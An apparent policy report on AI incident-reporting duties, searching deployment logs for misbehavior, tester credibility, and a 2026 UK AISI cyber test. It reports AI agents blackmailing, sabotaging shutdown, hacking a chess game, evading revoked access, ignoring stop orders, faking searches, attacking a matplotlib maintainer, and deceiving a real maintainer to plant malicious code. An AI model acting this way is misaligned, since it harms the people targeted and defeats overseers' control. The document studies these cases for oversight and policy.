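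The newspaper article is less likely to start a deadline. If it says only that researchers accuse the model of injuring a worker, the press office has learned of an accusation. But if a press officer opens the linked preprint and forwards it to the safety team that afternoon, the deadlines in New York and Illinois would probably start on day 2 and end on day 5, the day the email arrives.

By day 5 the developer has transcripts, a model version and a real injury. That should be enough for a reasonable belief, and it probably makes a causal link reasonably likely. The developer should then report at once under Article 73, even if its first report is incomplete, because the 15 days are an outer limit. If other warehouses are still using the model, the developer may also have discovered an imminent risk of serious injury. In that case the states' 24-hour rule would require disclosure by day 6.

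The laboratory result on day 20 matters less than a developer might expect. The New York and Illinois deadlines passed twelve days earlier, and California's ends that same day. The reproduction is evidence about what happened in the warehouse, not a new incident, since nobody gets hurt in it and the developer set out to produce the behavior. If the attempt had failed, the developer could have amended the reports it had already filed.

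If the preprint had contained only simulated tests, as the shutdown and blackmail studies did, none of the due dates in the table would apply. The developer would know on day 5 what the researchers had found and could confirm it on day 20, but no reporting deadline would start.

### Ignoring a paper and the duty to investigate

On a literal reading of the state laws, a developer that never reads a paper may avoid a duty to report its findings, because it has not discovered or learned anything from it. But US courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid confirming a fact as though they knew it. An attorney general could argue that a company did this if it told its staff not to open testers' emails. It is an open question whether a court would apply that doctrine to these reporting duties.

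The developer's own promises may limit it more. California requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. New York will require the same from 2027, in more detail, and Illinois from 2028. If a developer's framework says that its staff review outside research, failing to do so could be a violation even if there was no incident to report. But the developer writes the framework and can leave such a promise out.

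Reading a paper can also limit what a developer may say in public. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer reads a credible paper suggesting that its model can evade its control in a way that could cause a disaster. If the developer then flatly denied the risk, it would find it harder to argue that the denial was reasonable, even if the paper described only tests.

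None of the state reporting sections explicitly requires developers to investigate outside findings. They have nothing like the US consumer product rule, under which a regulator treats a firm as knowing what a diligent investigation would have shown. The EU goes further by imposing a duty to keep track of incidents. Under Article 73, a provider must also investigate after it reports a serious incident, assess the risk and take corrective action, as Taylor Wessing explains. Because that duty to investigate begins after a report of harm, it doesn't cover a test result that might be an early sign of harm nobody has noticed.

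This gives developers an incentive not to search their records. In the version of the warehouse case where the preprint contains only simulated tests, a conscientious developer reads it, searches its records for ignored stop commands, and finds the warehouse injury on day 30. Its report would then be due by day 33 in New York and Illinois, and by day 45 in California. A developer that skipped the search would not find the injury on day 30, and would probably have no deadline under the state laws unless its own framework had promised the search.

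## Whether the behavior appears in real use

A developer can search its deployment traffic to check whether behavior found by outside researchers has already occurred with its customers, though the state laws don't explicitly require this. It would first need to describe the behavior, such as a threat by the model to reveal private information unless somebody complies. The search would miss most real cases if the description also required an executive and an affair, but it would include ordinary reminders about unpaid invoices if the description covered every kind of pressure.

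A classifier, usually a language model itself, then checks each stored conversation or agent log against the description. People read the ones it flags, discard the false matches, and divide the number of confirmed cases by the number of conversations and logs searched. For shutdown resistance, the logs would have to include the commands the agent ran, because an agent can rewrite a shutdown script without mentioning it in the chat.

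### The arithmetic of rare behavior

Suppose a developer searches 10 million conversations, and the model has made a threat in one of every million. That gives ten real cases, and a classifier that catches 99% of them will probably find them all. But if it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, it will return about 10,000 false hits. In many of these, people would probably be discussing the blackmail study or writing fiction about rogue AI. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person more than 800 hours.

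A second classifier that rejected 99% of the false hits would leave only about 100. But this works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, and two language models could easily misclassify the same short story.

If the search finds nothing, the developer can still put an upper bound on how often the behavior occurs. When the true rate is p, the chance that n conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer that fully checks n conversations and finds no case can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this bound to a product that handles a million conversations a day.

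| Conversations checked, with no case found | Upper limit on the rate | Cases that limit would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | About 2 a week |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | About 1 a month |

These limits assume that the search caught every case. If the classifier misses half of them, each limit doubles. The developer has no confirmed real cases to test the classifier on, so it may not know how many the classifier misses. It could use transcripts from outside tests instead, but a threat made in real use might be worded quite differently.

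It also helps to search for the situation that triggers the behavior. For blackmail, that might be one where an agent learns that somebody plans to replace it and knows something embarrassing about that person. If the developer found 50 such situations and no threats, the model's blackmail rate in situations like those would probably be below about 6%, compared with 96% in Anthropic's test. If the developer found no such situations, the search would provide no evidence about how the model responds to them.

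### What developers have measured

OpenAI has published the most detailed example of this kind of measurement. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. Language models then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behavior. After the release, the same graders searched real conversations with the new model for the same behaviors. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

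One of the 20 behaviors was a mild form of deception called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this in about 35 of every 100,000 replies in real use, while the forecast from replayed conversations was fewer than 2. Most forecasts were much closer, typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but a miss this large is a good reason to check real traffic as well.

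Replaying real conversations largely solves the problem of models recognizing tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it flagged about 5% of both the real and the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

However, the main analysis excluded business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attachments and everything sent through the API. A company that wanted an email agent would probably build it on the API, so this analysis could not have found the blackmail study's behavior where it seems most likely to occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so it would probably miss threats that a model made once per million messages.

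Williams and colleagues also replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model imitated the responses of the software tools so that the agent couldn't damage live systems. Another model, asked to pick the real session from pairs of real and replayed ones, did no better than chance. A developer could investigate a shutdown finding with the same setup by inserting stop requests into the sessions, much as Biyani and colleagues did with other records.

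OpenAI describes another way to find problems in past conversations on its alignment blog. AI judges look for places where a user's mood worsens, then check whether the model did something wrong that might have caused it. This method could find an agent that ignored a user's order to stop, but it would be less likely to find hidden sabotage, because a user who hasn't noticed the sabotage has no reason to be upset.

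Privacy limits how freely staff can read conversations. Anthropic built Clio to study patterns across many conversations while protecting users' privacy. The online post *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* suggests building on tools like Clio to look for scheming in real use. Researchers would read the worst examples first. If even those looked harmless, they could stop and repeat the search a few months later. Otherwise, they would study why the model had schemed and estimate how often it did so.

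None of these methods began as a response to an outside finding. OpenAI chose which behaviors to measure, and it did so to forecast how new models would behave. UK AISI has reviewed its own past transcripts, but they come from tests rather than customer use.

### What developers say about real use

Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no real cases like those in its blackmail study. This is weaker evidence of their absence than a search that found none would be. Anthropic thought the exact scenarios were unlikely to occur, but it expected the risk of similar ones to grow as companies used agents more widely.

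OpenAI has said it has no evidence that deployed models could suddenly "flip a switch" and begin significantly harmful scheming. That statement does not cover milder deception, such as calculator hacking.

Developers have also disclosed real misbehavior. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled for a report on frontier AI risks, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It excludes tests designed to elicit misbehavior. Anthropic's safety reports on its models are the source of 21 cases, and an OpenAI blog post is the source of three. The compilers believe that most of these 24 happened in real use. The other 20 come from the compilers' own tests of what models can do and from companies that shared cases anonymously.

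In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived somebody. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so the compilers conclude that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is some evidence that searching traffic can find such behavior, although an agent that had erased its logs would have been unlikely to end up in the catalogue. The compilers say they can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

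### What a developer cannot search

A developer can't search every conversation, because users delete some and some businesses arrange for the developer not to store theirs. Even stored conversations may be off limits. Williams and colleagues, for example, used only those from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Anyone can download and run an open-weights model, so the developer usually has no record of what it does on other people's computers. If a company ran an email agent on such a model and the agent threatened an executive, the company might be the only one with the logs.

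Past traffic also can't contain situations that haven't happened yet. If businesses started letting agents manage their inboxes last month, researchers could learn little from years of ordinary chats about what those agents will do. Williams and colleagues likewise acknowledge that replaying old conversations may not expose risks that come from a new model's abilities.

### Nearly 700 reported cases

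Outside researchers have looked for real cases without access to developers' records. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched X, with funding from UK AISI. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also counted "scheming-related" behavior, which could be misaligned but not covert, or covert but not misaligned.

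The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model filtered out about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

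Most of these were weak cases. Of them, 516 scored 5, which means that scheming seems more likely than a mundane explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor, or the report's credibility is in some doubt. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

To check Claude's scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude agreed with their consensus slightly more than they agreed with each other, which is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to measure a small error rate. Claude kept about 0.5% of the posts it scored. If it wrongly kept 0.4% of the irrelevant ones, those mistakes would account for more than 700 of the 895 reports. The check therefore can't rule out that most of the reports are wrong, though it doesn't show that they are.

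Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their data. People can fake screenshots or exaggerate what happened, and it is often hard to distinguish scheming from a malfunction. But most people who encounter a misbehaving agent probably never post about it on X, and employees may not be allowed to, so the researchers think the true number of cases is almost certainly higher than the number in their data. They can't estimate a rate, because they don't know how many interactions went normally.

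Monthly incidents rose from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only by a factor of 1.7. Models may have become more likely to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the rise could also reflect wider use of agents or changes in what people report. Several popular agents came out during those months.

The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in its automated monitor, says that the AI systems in the study directly caused harm. Some of them did, such as a coding agent that deleted a company's live systems, including two and a half years of students' submitted work. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that the more severe harms may be due to limited ability, such as misunderstanding an instruction, rather than scheming.

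A few cases resemble the shutdown tests. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another agent's operator revoked its access to the chat service Discord, and the agent then took over a different agent's account and kept posting. The Discord case is closer to what Palisade found, because the agent got around a control instead of just continuing to work. The email case is harder to interpret, because an agent that had lost track of the order to stop might look much the same to an observer.

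The study also includes many cases of deception. In one, an agent running on a Kimi model pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer most resembles the blackmail test, and it was the only case to score 8.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the code. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping."

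The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, the operator called the project a social experiment and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. He said that when the agent told him about the negative reaction, he replied only that it should act more professionally. He left the agent running for six more days.

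The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down if it was right, but also not to be an "asshole." Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the usual jailbreak tricks.

How far the agent acted on its own is uncertain. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it wrote and published the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The operator's story can't be verified, and the only public record of the agent's activity is what it did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The AI Incident Database reproduces one of Shambaugh's posts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and its title for the incident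 says that the agent "allegedly" published the attack. Lynch and colleagues write, without that qualification, that the agent published it to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. That motive is plausible, but the agent may just have been acting out the combative character in its file.

If the agent did act alone, the case supports part of what the blackmail study suggested. An agent with an ordinary task attacked the person blocking it, although nobody had told it to and no researcher had removed its other options. But blackmail requires a threat, usually to reveal a secret, and this agent published its accusations without first demanding anything in exchange for silence. It also wasn't facing replacement. The case is therefore evidence that agents may try to damage people's reputations in real use, but only weak evidence that they will blackmail someone to avoid being shut down.

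The case also shows how a developer searching its logs could miss part of what happened. The operator said he had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A developer might have found the rejected code in its logs but not the attack, or the attack but not the events that led to it.

### What an empty search shows, and who could check it

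A search of real use that finds no cases is more informative about shutdown resistance than about blackmail, because people often stop agents. A developer could collect 10,000 clear requests to stop. If its agents had obeyed all of them, the failure rate for similar requests would probably be below 3 in 10,000. That would be strong evidence that the resistance in Palisade's tests seldom affects the developer's customers.

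The same developer might search 100 million conversations for blackmail and find no threats, but also no agent that had both a motive and a secret to use. It could reasonably tell customers that blackmail was very rare in the traffic it had searched, but not that the model would behave well if such a situation arose. It would also have learned little about how the model behaved for customers whose records it couldn't search.

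For now, outsiders would mostly have to take the developer's word for such a result. The most direct check would be for an independent auditor or a government institute to rerun the search on the same records. An auditor could also test the search without reading customers' conversations. It could write realistic transcripts that contain the behavior, have the developer mix them into the traffic, and count how many the search finds. This would show how much the classifier misses, but not whether the developer searched all the records it claimed to.

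Researchers without access to a company's data can estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had newer models write replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's recent traffic. That is accurate enough for a rough check on common problems. However, OpenAI notes that people who volunteered their chats may not represent more sensitive uses, and old chats can't show how an agent behaves with access to a company's email.

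Large business customers may be better placed to check for blackmail or shutdown resistance. If they keep logs of their own agents, they can search those logs without the developer's permission, including traffic the developer never stored. One company's records would be too few to show that a behavior is rare across all users, but a single confirmed case would show that it happens outside tests.

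## How far the testers' missions and interests affect their credibility

Most people who hear about a bad test result have no logs to check, so they have to decide how far to trust the testers. Critics say that some testers exist to warn about AI, use their findings to raise money, and want governments to regulate the industry. All three are true of Palisade, which says so openly.

### The charge against the testers

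Palisade Research describes its purpose as helping the public and institutions learn enough to prevent "permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents." The group presumably already considers such agents a serious danger. Its December 2025 fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, opens its account of the year with the shutdown results and models that cheated at chess by hacking the game. At the time, Palisade had about seven months of funding left, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations up to $1,133,000.

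Palisade's head of strategy also supports grantmaking at that fund, which Palisade discloses on its website. His role there doesn't show that he influenced the offer, but a skeptical reader would want to know about it. Palisade has also received about $3.5 million from a funder concerned about AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *Palisade Research General Support* lists a 2024 grant of $1,680,000, and Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* lists another $1,843,463.

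Palisade Research also takes positions on regulation. It briefs members of Congress and offers to help policymakers draft proposals. In 2024, it asked the US Department of Commerce to strengthen proposed reporting requirements for AI developers, so it had a position on reporting before it published the shutdown results. Its executive director, Ladish, said in *All Compute Is Food*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the only strategy he really expects to work is an international agreement not to let AI systems rapidly improve themselves until people understand them much better.

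Some critics extend the charge to the whole field. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, blames effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, for what he considers unfounded panic. According to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, he thinks its followers are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, made a milder point, telling Transformer that people in AI safety often talk about showing policymakers "scary demos" to get more funding. He considers that a valid tactic, as long as nobody confuses the demos with scientific measurements.

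Ladish answers that having a view doesn't make research dishonest. A group that believes cigarettes cause cancer will want to prove it, but good researchers will also report negative results, because bad methods would damage their cause. He adds that he and his colleagues don't think current models pose the loss-of-control danger that worries them most.

Palisade's record gives him some support. It worked with the research organization RAND on whether extra training on biology texts would make a model a better laboratory assistant for an attacker, and it published the reassuring finding that this was unlikely to help. But one example can't show how many reassuring results a group has left unpublished.

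### The other parties' interests

A company that tests its rivals' models gains customers if those models look worse than its own. This motive doesn't explain Anthropic's blackmail study well, since Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did as badly as any model tested. But Anthropic also presents itself as the company that takes safety most seriously, so it might benefit from alarming results about everyone's models, including its own.

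A contractor has the opposite problem. If a developer pays for a test, or just provides the access it requires, the tester could lose the next job by writing a harsh report. Testers can reduce this pressure by spreading their funding. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement by a non-profit, says that support from several funders helps the organization stay independent while it works with AI companies and governments.

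Critics have accused METR of bias both for and against AI companies. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR gives Anthropic suspiciously positive reviews because METR's money ultimately comes from people with a stake in the company. Protos did not check the claim. METR says it refuses money from AI companies, although they give it substantial free use of their models for testing. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, instead treats METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as part of a campaign to slow AI companies down. Both accusations could be partly right, but readers can't determine from a list of METR's funders which way to correct its findings.

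Developers and their defenders have interests too, since a company that disputes a finding is defending a product. Séb Krier, who complained that papers on scheming "interpret cherry-picked results," works for Google DeepMind, whose models did badly in several of those papers. Sankar's company sells AI software. None of this makes their criticisms wrong, but it would be inconsistent to discount Palisade's findings because of its motives and then take a developer's rebuttal at face value.

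### How an honest search can mislead

A tester can publish a misleading result even if every transcript is genuine. It can try many scenarios and publish only the one in which the model behaves badly.

An online critic described Palisade's method as, roughly, thinking of an experiment, changing it until it looks scary, and then publishing it. A Palisade staff member replied that this was close but importantly different. He said the group looks for behavior that current models can show, that matters to its account of how people might lose control of AI, and that makes an impression on people outside the field. He said the shutdown work grew out of a memo he had written asking for demonstrations of instrumental convergence, in which staying on is useful for almost any goal. He conceded that the result didn't really demonstrate that, and said Palisade published it because it was surprising.

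Such a search can produce misleading hits, in which the model seems to misbehave because of some quirk of the scenario, such as an ambiguous instruction. If each scenario independently has a probability p of producing one, the chance of at least one in n scenarios is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per scenario, the chance of at least one in 50 scenarios is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

| Scenarios tried | Chance of at least one misleading hit |
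|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

Running the chosen scenario many times doesn't help, because repetition reduces the effect of chance variation between runs, while a quirk of the scenario is present in every run. If an ambiguous instruction confuses a model, it will probably do so in most of 100 runs, and the result will look very reliable.

Ladish says Palisade found the shutdown result in about the second thing it tried. If so, the relevant figure in the table is 4%, and the charge that Palisade searched until it found something scary is much weaker for its best-known finding. He accepts that other people couldn't have known how hard Palisade had searched, and that their skepticism was reasonable. He expects a determined searcher could get a model to do almost anything that isn't too complex.

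His statement has limits even if he remembers correctly. The 2% is invented. If 30% of shutdown scenarios contained a serious ambiguity, testing two would produce at least one misleading result about half the time. The public also sees the most striking results from the whole field. If 25 groups each tried only two scenarios and newspapers covered only the most alarming result, the chance that it was misleading would be back at 64%.

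Testers also have to decide what counts as misbehavior. Summerfield and colleagues examined Palisade's chess study and accepted that o3 had often hacked the game, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, compared with 8% for DeepSeek R1. But Palisade also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that it might just have been playing badly. They think most safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI, and that this worry could lead them to over-interpret a case like this. Many of the papers also come from a small, "tight-knit community" whose members may not challenge one another enough.

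The choice of scenario can greatly change the measured rate of misalignment. Perez describes a benchmark of realistic, entirely harmless scenarios in which resisting shutdown was among the least common forms of misalignment, at roughly 16%. That was well below the rates in scenarios designed to put models under pressure. A tester who wanted an alarming figure could get one without falsifying anything by choosing scenarios that put models under pressure.

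### What sponsorship does to medical research

Medical researchers have measured how much a sponsor's interests affect results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier reviews of drug and device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. A reader who checked only the methods would not have found the problem, because the sponsored studies were no worse than the others on the usual measures of quality, and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment.

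The effect can be much larger when companies compare their products with rivals'. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) looked at company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and found that 90% favored the sponsor's drug. As the title shows, these results can't all be true. Choices such as the dose of the rival drug can produce this pattern without fraud. An AI company that tests rivals' models with software built for its own could skew the results in a similar way, though in the 2025 exchange Anthropic and OpenAI each reported results that favored the other.

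Selective publication also affects credibility. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials in the FDA's files with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The comparison was possible only because companies had to register their trials with the FDA before they knew the results, and nobody keeps a similar record of the scenarios that testers run on AI models.

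These figures don't transfer directly to AI testing. A drug company's trial most resembles a developer's test of its own model, and Palisade doesn't sell a competing product. Some of the difference in medicine may also arise because companies choose trials they expect to succeed. But the medical evidence suggests that interests can shift results noticeably even when each study looks sound, and there is no obvious reason why only commercial interests would do this.

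### Which safeguards work, and who has used them

Publishing code and transcripts is the most common safeguard in this field. Summerfield and colleagues, who criticize much else, credit researchers with high standards on this point. Palisade says it published all its transcripts and code for the shutdown and chess experiments, and Anthropic released the code for its blackmail study. Critics can then find an ambiguous instruction or a scoring mistake, as DeepMind did with the shutdown test, but they can't see which scenarios the tester discarded.

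Publishing a test can also make it less useful, because newer models may learn about it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method meant to improve models' ethical reasoning, reran blackmail and espionage scenarios from Anthropic's release. None of the 48 runs ended in a harmful action, and the study concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. The study also did only three runs for each of 16 combinations of conditions, and a model that misbehaved half the time under one combination would still show no failures in three runs one time in eight.

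Testers could deal with the search problem most directly by reporting every scenario they tried. Palisade came close to this in its Misalignment Bounty, a contest that paid people for clear, reproducible examples of misbehaving agents. It reported 295 submissions and nine winners, so about 3% met its standard. That rate is weak evidence of how often models misbehave, because a submission could lose even if the model had misbehaved, but it shows how selective the published examples are. For the shutdown study, Ladish gave the number of tries only later, in replies to critics.

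Reporting results for every model tested partly provides the same safeguard. Palisade published results for all thirteen models it tested, including those that rarely resisted shutdown. A group that only wanted to alarm people could have left those out. Thorstad used the published results to argue that most of those for the twelve models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance.

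Researchers register a study in advance by publicly posting their prediction and planned analysis before they collect the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, studied large heart trials funded by the US government. Researchers began to register such trials in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, but afterwards only 2 of 25 did. Other things may have changed over the same period, but the fall from 57% to 8% suggests that researchers without a product to sell had also been reporting selectively.

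A few AI studies now preregister their experiments. *Narration-of-Thought* registered its prediction and what it would conclude if no model misbehaved, and none did. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of how safety instructions affect groups of AI agents in different languages, registered three of its four experiments, labeled the other exploratory, and deposited its conversation logs. The researchers had to replace models partway through the last experiment and recorded the substitutions in the registration, so preregistration is possible even when models turn over quickly.

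Preregistration is easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and hundreds of patients, whereas a researcher could run an AI scenario, see that it works and register it the same day. Preregistration is also better suited to confirming a finding than to discovering one. Palisade couldn't have registered a result it didn't expect, though it could have registered the follow-up.

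Testers can make their work more credible by collaborating with a skeptic, which is hard to fake. Summerfield and colleagues recommend adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test together and settle beforehand what each outcome would mean. Ladish and Nanda did something more modest when they talked after DeepMind's work and found that they agreed about task completion. Anthropic and OpenAI showed each other their findings before publishing, which probably removed some errors, but each designed its own tests.

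The most persuasive safeguard against a tester's bias is replication by a group that would prefer the opposite result. Google DeepMind had a reason to want Gemini to look safe, but its researchers still saw Gemini try to interfere with a shutdown, and Palisade's mission could not have influenced that observation. DeepMind also concluded that clear instructions solve the problem. That conclusion was convenient for a developer, so outside checks are useful. A BlueDot participant with no model to defend got the same result on o4-mini, but Palisade reported exceptions.

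### Unchecked claims and reproduced results

A tester's credibility matters most when nobody else has checked the claim, and much less once others have reproduced the result. A journalist who reads a thread on X an hour after Palisade posts it has little else to judge it by, and should ask how many scenarios Palisade tried and whether the transcripts are available.

When an independent group successfully repeats testers' findings, and the replications are fairly reliable, the gap in trust between those testers narrows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader expects 90% of one tester's unchecked findings to hold up and 60% of another's. An independent group then repeats one finding from each. If a replication succeeds nine times in ten when the finding is real and one time in ten when it isn't, a success raises the reader's confidence to about 99% in the first tester's finding and 93%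 in the second's. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about six.

Replication confirms only what the second group repeated. Someone who reruns Palisade's code can confirm that o4-mini sabotages the shutdown in Palisade's scenario, but not that the scenario was a fair choice. A tester's motives therefore still matter when judging how typical the behavior is and the tester's interpretation of it, even when nobody doubts the transcripts. Apollo Research warned in 2024 that evaluations could not yet withstand the scrutiny they would face if a company challenged them in court.

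A developer is in a better position than the journalist, because it can usually rerun a published test on its own model within days. If it distrusts Palisade, it has good reason to rerun the test before acting on the result, but little reason to ignore it. Once the developer has reproduced the behavior itself, Palisade's fundraising has no bearing on whether the model did it.

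## A government test that reached real people, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in a UK AISI test tried to deceive real people, although nobody had told them to. Anthropic's blackmail study and Palisade's shutdown tests, by contrast, put nobody at risk. The AISI case is hard to classify because a government body had set up the test and it apparently harmed nobody. It also offers rare evidence of whether a model treats real targets the way it treats simulated ones.

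### The test

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent tries to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It made 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters, both of which it describes as common practice in evaluations of advanced models.

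In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to deceive the project's maintainer, who refused the code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, UK AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

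Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are poor estimates of how likely each model is to go out of bounds, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the internet, and later agents found and used them. The results also don't show that the other five models were safe. They had 44 runs among them, about nine each on average, and a model that went out of bounds 21% of the time would still have about a 12% chance of staying in bounds for all nine.

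The test's design encouraged the behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended rules, and UK AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent acted the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

### Discovery, containment and review

On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, UK AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. The behavior had begun on July 25, so detection took about three days. The alert came from general network monitoring, and UK AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It has since been adding one,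 along with tighter controls on internet access.

Before publishing its account, UK AISI told GitHub about the agents' activity, much of which had taken place there. Axios reports that GitHub confirmed the agents had violated its terms of service. The two organizations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had contacted. UK AISI also contacted other affected parties.

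UK AISI then searched its older tests for similar unnoticed behavior. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages. UK AISI has said there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but a scan of test transcripts couldn't have detected such activity.

A first search can also miss cases. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

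In its first account, UK AISI said it planned an independent review by METR and was still settling the scope. By October it was sharing the transcripts with METR, but by mid-November its blog listed no post about the outcome. METR also has an agreement with Anthropic, initially for eight weeks, to review Anthropic's four incidents, but that review does not cover UK AISI's test.

### Whether Mythos 5 had reason to think its targets were simulated

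During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and described them as simulated. If it had good reason to believe that, its conduct would be weak evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real. UK AISI published an investigation of this question in October 2026.

Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the point just before it submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, while a simulator supplied the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

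After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. They counted preparing a harmful action as continuing the attack, so the model may not have attempted the action in some of these runs.

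Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it pointed out that the maintainer used AI coding tools and welcomed contributions, which is true of many real programmers. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the environment was artificial, although it was 2026. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of it.

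Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave clearly invalid reasons, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. It gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning," most likely because it was trying to complete its task. Palisade and Google DeepMind explain resistance to shutdown similarly. But the evidence for a motive in Mythos 5 is indirect, because it comes from what the model wrote and how it behaved in further simulations.

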